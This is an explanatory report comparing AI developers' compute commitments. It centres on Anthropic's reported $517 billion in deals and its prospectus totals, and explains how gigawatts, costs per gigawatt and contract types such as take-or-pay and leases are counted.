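# Anthropic's $517 billion compute commitments compared with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

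## What is a compute commitment, and what do gigawatts and dollars measure?

A compute commitment is a signed agreement to buy, rent or lease computing capacity ("compute") for training and running AI models. In September 2026, the news outlet The Information counted at least 14.8 gigawatts and up to $517 billion in contracts signed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This report compares Anthropic's commitments with those of Google, Meta, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which is now part of SpaceX. These five are probably the AI developers with the most compute.

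No single headline number can rank the five companies' compute commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google and Meta mostly own their machines and use many of them for things other than frontier AI, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. A rental contract can run for a decade or more, whereas companies usually report construction spending by the quarter or year. Companies also announce gigawatts for machines that are running, under contract or only hoped for.

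### Why labs buy years ahead

A frontier lab, a company that trains some of the world's most capable models, needs compute for training, for the experiments that precede it, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. The compute needed for inference grows with sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the end of 2025. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, also increase demand for compute. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, the chipmaker's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model. The upper end of that range may be exaggerated, since Nvidia benefits from higher demand for chips.

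Nobody can get capacity on this scale at short notice. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a customer first has to find the land, power and building, which Huang said are often two or three years away. Chips are also scarce, and Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least about the end of 2027. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of two years, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A lab growing that fast has to order capacity based on a sales forecast. It will turn customers away if it orders too little, and may owe money for idle machines if it orders too much.

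### What a gigawatt counts

A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about an eleventh of New York City's peak electricity demand. A data center's size in gigawatts is the electric power its equipment can draw, which doesn't determine how much computing the equipment can do.

A gigawatt figure also leaves open which equipment it covers. In Epoch AI's calculation for a data center built on Nvidia's GB200 systems, a server draws 1.53 watts in all for every watt its GPUs (the accelerators, or AI chips) draw at peak. Switches and other shared computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each GPU watt, and the GPUs take only about 41 percent of its power. "IT power" is what reaches all the computing equipment, while "site power" also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Google's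 and Amazon's buildings have less of this overhead, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 instead of 1.4 for them. For the 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database, 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of site power are both correct figures.

Both are peak figures. Because of idle time and maintenance, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

The amount of compute a site gets from each megawatt also depends on its chips. Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an older GPU) needed to match a site's peak arithmetic speed. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, has 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 50% more compute per megawatt.

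Newer chips widen such gaps, because their smaller transistors use less energy per operation and their designs shorten the distance data has to travel. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, both put 72 GPUs in one. According to the brokerage Bernstein, as reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Rubin rack can do 3.5 times as much arithmetic at peak as a Blackwell rack. The Rubin rack draws about 220 kilowatts and the Blackwell rack more than 100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* for the Blackwell figure, so peak arithmetic per watt rises at least 1.6-fold. Nvidia, which sells the chips, claims a 30-fold gain over late Blackwell systems in throughput per megawatt, which measures the output of a running system. On either measure, a gigawatt of capacity added in 2028 will do considerably more work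 than one added in 2025.

How many chips is a gigawatt? Bernstein's assumptions of October 2026, set out in Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), give an answer for Rubin:

1. Start with 1,000 megawatts of site power and divide by 1.15 to remove cooling and losses. That leaves about 870 megawatts of IT power.
2. Take 90 percent of it for the accelerator racks, which is about 783 megawatts.
3. Divide by 220 kilowatts per rack, which gives 3,557 racks.
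4. Multiply by 72 GPUs per rack, for about 256,000 GPUs.

Google's own accelerator, the TPU v7, comes in systems of 64 chips that draw about 80 kilowatts, so the same steps give 9,783 systems, or about 626,000 chips, per gigawatt. Nvidia's own figure of 1.5 million GPUs for a 4.25-gigawatt campus works out to about 350,000 per gigawatt, more than Bernstein's inputs give. If Nvidia was counting IT power, Bernstein's inputs would give about 295,000, which closes less than half of the gap. The public figures allow little more precision than a range of 250,000 to 350,000 Nvidia GPUs per gigawatt.

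### What a gigawatt costs to build

In October 2025 OpenAI executives put the cost at around $50 billion, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* multiplied that by more than 20 gigawatts to reach the trillion in its title. Bernstein's estimate a year later is lower, between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion per gigawatt of site power depending on the accelerator. Rubin is at the top of the range, and Eastmoney gives the split:

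| Part of a one-gigawatt Rubin data center | Cost, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator racks, including memory and networking | 26.8 | 68% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
| Power equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Total | 39.5 | 100% |

The GPUs make up a little over half the cost of each rack, or about $14 billion per gigawatt. Cheaper chips lower the cost per gigawatt by less than their prices suggest. A TPU system costs only about a third as much as a Rubin rack, but it draws much less power, so a gigawatt can power nearly three times as many TPU systems, for a total of $39 billion.

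Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, or roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. Huang's figure in August 2026 was $60 billion. Nvidia hopes to receive $40 billion of that, up from $25 billion in the Blackwell generation and $18 billion in the one before. The $40 billion assumes a customer who buys across Nvidia's range, including a separate line of inference chips. Estimates already differed in 2025, when *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cited $35 billion from Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

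Bernstein's own estimate has changed too, falling from $47 billion in June 2026. The analysts lowered their forecast of memory prices and the amount of storage in each rack, but part of the fall comes from no longer counting some external storage. About $40 billion per gigawatt of site power is a reasonable working figure for late 2026, with Nvidia's $60 billion as the high end. A site that has to generate its own electricity would probably cost more.

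Once the site is running, electricity is a small part of the yearly cost. Bernstein puts the power bill at $1.3 billion a year, assuming a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Depreciation, the yearly loss in value of what the owner has bought, is $6.6 billion if the cost is spread over six years. Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt of IT power at about $8.5 billion. That cost depends on how quickly the chips go out of date, and their owner bears the risk. Epoch AI finds that the cost rises to $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

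### Who owns the machines and who bears the loss

Labs can secure capacity without owning any of it, and their contracts divide the risk in quite different ways.

| Kind of commitment | Who owns the machines | Who loses if demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay cloud contract | The cloud provider | The lab, which owes a minimum payment even for capacity it leaves idle |
| Equipment lease | A leasing company | The lab; after a default, the lenders and any guarantor |
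| Building lease | The tenant or its suppliers; the landlord owns only the building | The tenant, which owes rent on an empty hall; after a default, the landlord, its lenders and any guarantor |
| Chip order | The buyer, after delivery | The buyer |
| "Up to" ceiling | Usually the supplier | The lab for the firm part, the supplier for anything it builds beyond that |
| Letter of intent | Nobody yet | Nobody, unless a supplier builds before there is a contract |

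Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, contains clear examples of take-or-pay commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the amounts owed to three cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity: at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the providers deliver. Its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

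Some cloud contracts are less binding. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in the Colossus data centers through May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The investor site InterCapital puts the contract at up to $45 billion over its term. If Anthropic gave notice, it would still owe about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion.

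The equipment lease is more elaborate. In one described by Epoch AI, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic owes the lease payments even if demand is lower than expected. If it stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and Broadcom covers most of the lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors who put in $4.5 billion without that protection get 8.5 percent interest, while most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent. The unprotected investors are also repaid later, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates.

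Those racks need a building, and at Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the same program, the developer TeraWulf builds and owns the halls through project companies. Fluidstack, a neocloud (a newer, smaller cloud provider that mainly rents out accelerators), leases them for an initial ten years and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google backs Fluidstack's rent payments. Building leases tend to last longer than the chips. For example, capefearadvisors lists a twenty-year TeraWulf lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. A tenant would have to fill the same hall with several generations of accelerators over such a term, and pay for each.

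A chip order is simpler because the buyer bears the risk of weak demand. Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, and it will be left with them if customers don't come. But the seller sometimes takes on part of this risk. Nvidia now gives some neoclouds a take-or-pay guarantee on part of a new site so that banks will lend for the rest, and in return it gets a share of the revenue above the guaranteed floor.

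Most of the confusion in headlines comes from ceilings and letters of intent. InterCapital reports that in April 2026 Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts. Because the dollar figure is a minimum and the gigawatt figure is a maximum, dividing one by the other does not give a price per gigawatt. A letter of intent usually sets out a plan without obliging either side to carry it out. Nvidia said that OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" come to about 12 gigawatts, a figure that combines signed contracts with plans.

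### Why obligations and capital expenditure do not add up

A renter reports purchase and lease obligations, which are future payments under signed contracts. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of these in its filing of 10 November 2026, most of it for computing. The commitments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An owner reports capital expenditure, which is money spent on assets it will keep, such as data centers and chips. Nvidia expected the five largest cloud and internet companies to spend a total of nearly $800 billion in 2026. Anthropic's total is larger, but it covers nearly two decades, while theirs covers a single year. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

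Even one-year figures for rent and capital expenditure measure different things. Rent has to cover the provider's electricity, staff, interest and profit, and the lab owns nothing at the end. A gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, and $8.5 billion a year to own and run, according to its later cost model. A lab that rented it at cost for ten years would report $85 billion of obligations at signing. A company that built it would report $38 billion of capital expenditure, and more later when it replaced the chips. The consultancy Creative Strategies similarly warns that revenue from a one-time sale of racks and revenue from a yearly rental have different costs behind them and last for different lengths of time.

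Adding capital expenditure to rental obligations counts the same machines twice. When Google builds a data center and rents it to Anthropic, the cost appears in Google's capital expenditure and the rent in Anthropic's obligations. Gigawatts can also be counted twice. The leased TPU systems total more than one gigawatt, and the five Fluidstack sites intended to house them total 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, but Anthropic does not get 2.43 gigawatts from the two combined.

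## What makes up Anthropic's 14.8 gigawatts and $517 billion?

Reporters at The Information calculated the $517 billion by adding up the deals Anthropic had made since October 2025, using public statements and earlier press reports. They published the total on 6 September 2026 in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic had published no such total.

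The count leaves out the 1 to 2 gigawatts Anthropic had secured before October 2025 and any unreported deals. It probably also leaves out letters of intent. Anthropic has signed more than a dozen of these with American data center developers, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026).

### How demand outran the plan

Anthropic originally planned to buy less. Around December 2025, it told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029, according to Parekh. It had already announced three large deals by then. In October, Anthropic said it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, for "tens of billions of dollars", with well over a gigawatt due in 2026. On 12 November, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion program to build data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York. Six days later, Anthropic (2025) announced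 a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia in which it promised to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud and to contract for up to a gigawatt more.

Anthropic (2026) reported in early April that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in less than two months. The Information traces the rush for capacity to Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and Cowork, a similar agent for office work. It reports that demand for the two "took the company by surprise".

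Customers soon noticed the shortage. Anthropic capped how much developers could use and moved toward charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). It also raised prices for its heaviest business users, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* reports. In April, Anthropic admitted that growth had hurt reliability and performance for both free and paying users, especially at peak hours. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute", according to GeekWire.

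Anthropic had begun making larger purchases that same month. On 6 April it announced a deal for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, and a month later it put the size at 5 gigawatts. Google provides part of this capacity as a cloud service, and Broadcom supplies TPUs for the rest, according to Google Cloud (2026). Broadcom's share is about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. In a securities filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom warned that Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on its "continued commercial success". Neither Anthropic nor Google announced a price, but ServerNews reports a figure of $200 billion.

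Two more deals followed in April. One was a multi-year deal with the neocloud CoreWeave on undisclosed terms, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* reports that the capacity is Nvidia GPUs. The other was the Amazon contract for up to 5 gigawatts.

Most of this capacity would arrive in 2027 or later, so it did little to help customers who were hitting their usage limits in the spring of 2026. SpaceX could help sooner because its Colossus 1 data center was already running. In May, it rented the whole site to Anthropic for use within the month, providing more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and stopped tightening them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers.

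Over the summer Anthropic turned to smaller suppliers and to a chipmaker it had used less. On 6 July TeraWulf (2026) announced a twenty-year lease with Anthropic in Kentucky. On 22 July AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 GPUs, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic itself had not announced any of the three deals that came next:

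- Riot Platforms, like TeraWulf a former bitcoin miner, described its tenant in Rockdale, Texas, only as a "leading frontier AI lab". Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).
- Nscale's $45 billion contract is certain, because its shareholder Aker reported it in a regulatory notice. The customer's name comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, as Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* explains.
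- The $35 billion Lambda contract rests entirely on unnamed sources, who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026).

### The deals and their original terms

The table gives the terms as of The Information's count. An asterisk marks a price reported by the press, not announced by the companies.

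| Date | Supplier | Chips | Capacity | Price, $ billion | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | TPU | Well over 1 GW | "Tens of billions" | Not given | Anthropic |
| 12 November 2025 | Fluidstack | Not given | Not given | 50 | Not given | Anthropic |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin | Up to 1 GW | 30 | Not given | Anthropic |
| 6 April 2026 | Google with Broadcom | TPU | 5 GW | 200* | Not given | Anthropic, ServerNews |
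| April 2026 | CoreWeave | Nvidia | Not given | Not given | Several years | The Next Web, Converge Digest |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW | More than 100 | 10 years | Anthropic |
| 6 May 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia | More than 0.3 GW | Up to 45* | To May 2029 | Anthropic, Converge Digest |
| 6 July 2026 | TeraWulf | None (building only) | 0.401 GW | 19 | 20 years | TeraWulf |
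| 22 July 2026 | AMD | MI450 | Up to 2 GW | Not given | Not given | AMD |
| 10 August 2026 | Riot Platforms | None (building only) | 0.191 GW | 9.1 | 20 years | The Block |
| Late August 2026 | Nscale | Nvidia Rubin | 0.46 GW | 45 | 6 years | Data Centre Review |
| 31 August 2026 | Lambda | Nvidia | Not given | 35* | Not given | The Next Web |

Four suppliers also agreed to invest in Anthropic. Amazon could invest up to $25 billion under the April agreement, Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Microsoft and AMD up to $5 billion each. Together they could supply up to $45 billion of the money Anthropic needs to pay its bills.

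### How close the deals come to the two totals

The priced deals in the table, excluding the two building leases, add up to $505 billion, or 98 percent of The Information's figure. That sum assumes the $200 billion covers both Google deals. This seems right because Parekh gives Amazon and Google a combined 11 gigawatts and more than $300 billion, and 11 gigawatts is the total of Amazon's 5 and the two Google deals' 5 and 1.

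That leaves $12 billion unexplained. The CoreWeave contract could account for some of it, and ServerNews lists two more suppliers, Akamai and Volta Infra, without giving prices. Riot's $9.1 billion lease alone would cover most of the remainder, while TeraWulf's $19 billion lease would exceed it.

The gigawatts are harder to reconstruct. The same priced deals come to only 12.76 gigawatts, because Lambda and Fluidstack have no announced capacity. Two quite different ways of filling the gap end up close to 14.8:

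| Deals included | Gigawatts | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack | 12.76 | 505 |
| The same, plus AMD's 2 GW | 14.76 | 505 |
| The same, plus AMD's 2 GW and both building leases | 15.35 | 533 |
| The same without AMD, plus both leases and 1.43 GW for Fluidstack's sites | 14.78 | 533 |
| The Information's count | At least 14.8 | Up to 517 |

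So the count probably included AMD's "up to 2 GW". With AMD and without the leases, the capacity adds up to close to 14.8 GW, and the known prices total less than $517 billion, which leaves room for contracts with undisclosed prices. Adding the leases would put the known prices $16 billion over the $517 billion total.

It would also be the sensible way to count, because AMD's chips could end up in the leased buildings, and adding the two deals together would then count the same gigawatts twice. The companies have yet to choose the data centers for AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, and nobody has said which chips will go into TeraWulf's building (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

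This reconstruction is uncertain. Parekh lists the TeraWulf lease among the deals that make up the $517 billion, so the reporters may have included it and valued another deal at less than its reported price. The match to within a few hundredths of a gigawatt is also weak evidence, because Google's first deal is for "well over" a gigawatt. TeraWulf and Riot state their capacity as IT power, while most of the other announcements don't specify what their gigawatts measure.

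Fluidstack's $50 billion may overlap with the Google deal. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, so the five Fluidstack sites intended for Anthropic, which total 1.43 gigawatts, would cost about $54 billion to build and equip. The $50 billion therefore seems to cover chips as well as construction. The chips planned for those sites are the leased TPU systems described earlier, for which the leasing company is borrowing up to $34.5 billion. If the $200 billion for Google's TPUs also covers those systems, the $517 billion total counts about $35 billion twice.

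The words "at least" and "up to" in the headline figures are also misleading because they suggest a minimum capacity and a maximum price, whereas the Amazon contract sets a maximum capacity and a minimum price. A draft prospectus later showed at least $518 billion owed to six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its similarity to the $517 billion total looks like a coincidence, since that total covers about a dozen suppliers.

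### Why the price per gigawatt varies so much

Dividing $517 billion by 14.8 gigawatts gives an average of about $35 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the $40 billion or so that a gigawatt costs to build, but the average doesn't mean much. It includes $85 billion for Lambda and Fluidstack with no known capacity and, if AMD is in the count, 2 gigawatts with no known price. The individual deals range from $20 billion per gigawatt to $150 billion:

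| Deal | $ billion per GW, whole contract | Years | $ billion per GW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 30 | Not given | Unknown |
| Google, both deals | 33 | Not given | Unknown |
| TeraWulf (building only) | 47 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Riot (building only) | 48 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Nscale | 98 | 6 | 16.3 |
| SpaceX | Up to 150 | 3 | Up to 50 |

The $100 billion that Anthropic has committed to Amazon over ten years is a minimum. Spread across the full 5 gigawatts, it is less than a quarter of the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run a gigawatt of IT power. At that cost, $100 billion would pay for an average of about 1.2 gigawatts over the ten years, or about 2.4 gigawatts if Amazon's own Trainium chips halved the cost. If Anthropic takes anything close to the full 5 gigawatts, it will probably pay several times the minimum.

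The slow build-up also makes the price per gigawatt look lower. Amazon expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt running for Anthropic by the end of 2026, with the rest coming later. A gigawatt that starts in 2031 would count in full toward the 5 gigawatts, but Anthropic would pay for it during only about half of the contract.

Chip type also affects the price per gigawatt. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says its chips offer high performance "at significantly lower cost", though he has an interest in selling them. The earlier comparison of Amazon's Indiana campus with Colossus 2 suggests that a gigawatt of Trainium also provides less compute, which would explain part of its lower price.

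Microsoft's $30 billion per gigawatt is doubtful because the announcement lists $30 billion of Azure capacity and up to a gigawatt of "additional" capacity, so the money may not cover that gigawatt. Google's figure is easier to believe. At Epoch AI's cost estimate, $200 billion would pay for 6 gigawatts for about four years, so the price is plausible if the contract is about that long.

Nscale's price of $16.3 billion per gigawatt per year is nearly double Epoch AI's cost estimate, and well above the $13 billion Epoch AI estimates if the computing equipment lasts only three years. Part of the difference is the hardware, since Nscale will install Nvidia's new Rubin systems. The rest presumably covers profit and the cost of borrowing for a young company. The contract is worth about three times the $14.6 billion at which investors had valued Nscale earlier in 2026 (Kobie, 2026, *Reports: Anthropic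 signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*).

Anthropic may have accepted Nscale's price because little Nvidia capacity for 2027 and 2028 was still for sale. That is likelier than paying for speed in the usual sense, since Nscale's chips only start coming online in late 2027, in the first of three buildings on its West Virginia campus, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Lambda's price per gigawatt is unknown, but at Nscale's rate $35 billion would buy about 360 megawatts for six years. Lambda's capacity will be in Texas, at a site being developed by Hut 8, another former bitcoin miner. Outlook Business, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Nvidia would hold the lease on the building, but The Next Web names Lambda as the leaseholder.

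The SpaceX deal is the clearest case of paying for speed, because the machines were already running when Anthropic needed them. But the figure of $150 billion per gigawatt probably overstates the premium. It was calculated by dividing the full monthly fee by the 300 megawatts in the first announcement, and Anthropic later rented more from SpaceX. Anthropic can also leave on 90 days' notice, a right that normally costs extra.

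The TeraWulf and Riot leases cover only buildings and power connections. Both cost about $2.4 billion per gigawatt per year, which suggests that this was the going rate in the summer of 2026. Riot's lease gives the tenant two five-year extensions, which could bring its value to about $16.1 billion, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*.

A Kentucky filing shows what the servers add. Anthropic will spend about $10 billion on equipment for the TeraWulf site, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. That works out to $25 billion per gigawatt, very close to Epoch AI's $26 billion for servers and networks. The lease and the servers together can then be compared with Nscale's six-year contract:

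1. Six years of rent at $0.95 billion a year comes to $5.7 billion.
2. Adding the servers brings the total to $15.7 billion, or about $39 billion per gigawatt.
3. Spread over six years, that is $6.5 billion per gigawatt per year.
4. Electricity at Bernstein's estimate of $1.3 billion a year brings it to about $7.8 billion.

This is less than half of what Nscale charges, but it excludes staff and server financing, and the servers may be cheaper than Rubin systems. Anthropic also takes on much more risk for the lower price, because after six years its chips would be aging and it would still owe about $13 billion in rent for the remaining fourteen years.

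## What did Anthropic's own filings show, and how much of it is binding?

Anthropic gave figures for these contracts in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The total quoted from successive versions rose from $518 billion on 29 September 2026 to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Anthropic signed or enlarged some contracts in that time, but most of the rise seems to come from counting contracts that the first total left out. About three quarters of the money is firm, meaning that the contracts behind it have no open exit right or unmet condition.

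### Why $518 billion matched the press count

Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft in June 2026. Reuters saw a version of it and reported on 29 September, in an article carried by KSL, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. The Information had counted $517 billion three weeks earlier, but the amounts behind the two totals are quite different:

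| Supplier | Prices reported in the press, $ billion | Draft prospectus, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | 200 | 272.3 |
| Amazon | More than 100 | 110 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Up to 45 | Up to 84.5 |
| Microsoft | 30 | 31.4 |
| AMD | Not given | More than 20 |
| Fluidstack | 50 | Not among the six |
| Nscale | 45 | Not among the six |
| Lambda | 35 | Not among the six |
| Total | 505 | 518 |

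For the six partners, the draft's figures are about $143 billion higher than those in press reports. The press total also includes $130 billion for Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda, which the draft's total leaves out. These differences nearly cancel, so the totals are close almost entirely by chance.

The largest gap is for Google's TPUs. The draft lists $111.1 billion for Google's cloud services and $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom. The lease described earlier, for which a special-purpose company borrows up to $34.5 billion, can be only a small part of the Broadcom leases.

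### What the later totals counted

More of the draft became public on 20 October. Parekh put the draft's computing bill at up to $750 billion, including up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda and up to $150 billion for capacity still under negotiation.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October, with a blank space where the total belonged. Readers had to build their own from separate amounts, which Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, sets out:

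| Kind of obligation | End of 2025, $ billion | 30 June 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | 54.6 | 265.6 |
| Leases signed but not yet started | 50.2 | 321.4 |
| Sum | 104.8 | 587.0 |

New and amended contracts added about $245 billion after 30 June, which would bring the total to roughly $832 billion. This figure is imprecise because the amounts partly overlap. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion.

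Two Fortune articles published the same day gave lower totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a total of $542–567 billion, adding $417 billion of commitments to an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic had left that estimate out of its own table of commitments. Kahn reported at least $475 billion for cloud capacity, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

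Forlini also wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion on 31 December 2025. This is almost certainly a misreading, because purchase commitments and leases that hadn't started came to only $104.8 billion on that date, and Anthropic didn't sign its large Amazon contract until April 2026. The prospectus gives amounts for both the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, so Forlini probably took the date from the column of 2025 figures.

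Kahn's "at least" is also doubtful. The $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which is exactly the sum of these amounts:

- Google's minimum at the time, $114.5 billion
- Amazon's minimum, $110 billion
- Microsoft's minimum, $44.9 billion
- SpaceX's maximum, $120.5 billion, most of which Anthropic can avoid by canceling

The $750 billion figure probably includes $125.2 billion of chip leases and the upper end of the TPU estimate, because adding both to the $475 billion gives $750.2 billion.

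Anthropic filled in the total it had left blank in its first amendment to the prospectus, on 2 November. The total was $895.4 billion, covering purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September and those signed afterward, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The 10 November amendment raised it to $900.9 billion.

Both figures leave out contracts with no fixed price. Anthropic estimated these at another $150–175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Adding them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion, but actual payments will depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, when and on what terms.

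The totals therefore don't form a single series:

| Date in 2026 | Total, $ billion | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least 518 | Six partners, including SpaceX's maximum | KSL |
| 21 October | Up to 750 | More suppliers, and capacity under negotiation | Parekh |
| 26 October | 542–567 | $417 billion of commitments and the TPU estimate | Forlini |
| 26 October | Up to 750 | Cloud contracts and chip leases, probably with the TPU estimate | Kahn |
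| 28 October | Roughly 800 | Compute commitments, with no breakdown | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, without the estimates | Rijo |
| 10 November | 900.9 | The same | EconoTimes |

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gives a price range for the shares but no new total for commitments. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the share sale had closed. The latest reported total is still $900.9 billion.

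From the September draft to the 2 November amendment, Google's minimum grew by $10.2 billion and Microsoft's by $13.5 billion, while SpaceX's maximum grew by $36 billion. Together, these changes account for about $60 billion, or 16 percent, of the $377 billion increase. The Broadcom leases may have grown too. The rest comes from suppliers outside the six, such as Nscale and Lambda, and probably from data center leases.

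Even the full prospectus doesn't name every supplier. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which disclosed the deal in its own filings, but *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. The deal may still be part of the total.

### How much Anthropic has to pay

In the September draft, Anthropic described about 80 percent of the $518 billion as non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the Broadcom-related leases add up to $413.7 billion, or 80 percent of the total. SpaceX and AMD make up the remaining 20 percent.

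The terms are strict. This table uses the 2 November minimums from Sean for the three cloud providers and the September figure for the leases:

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | No exit reported |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
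| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom-related leases | 161.2 | Five years | Only in the case of a default |

If Anthropic buys less than it committed to under its Google and Amazon contracts, it has to pay the difference at the end. For example, if it bought only $100 billion of services from Google, it would owe another $21.3 billion for services it never used.

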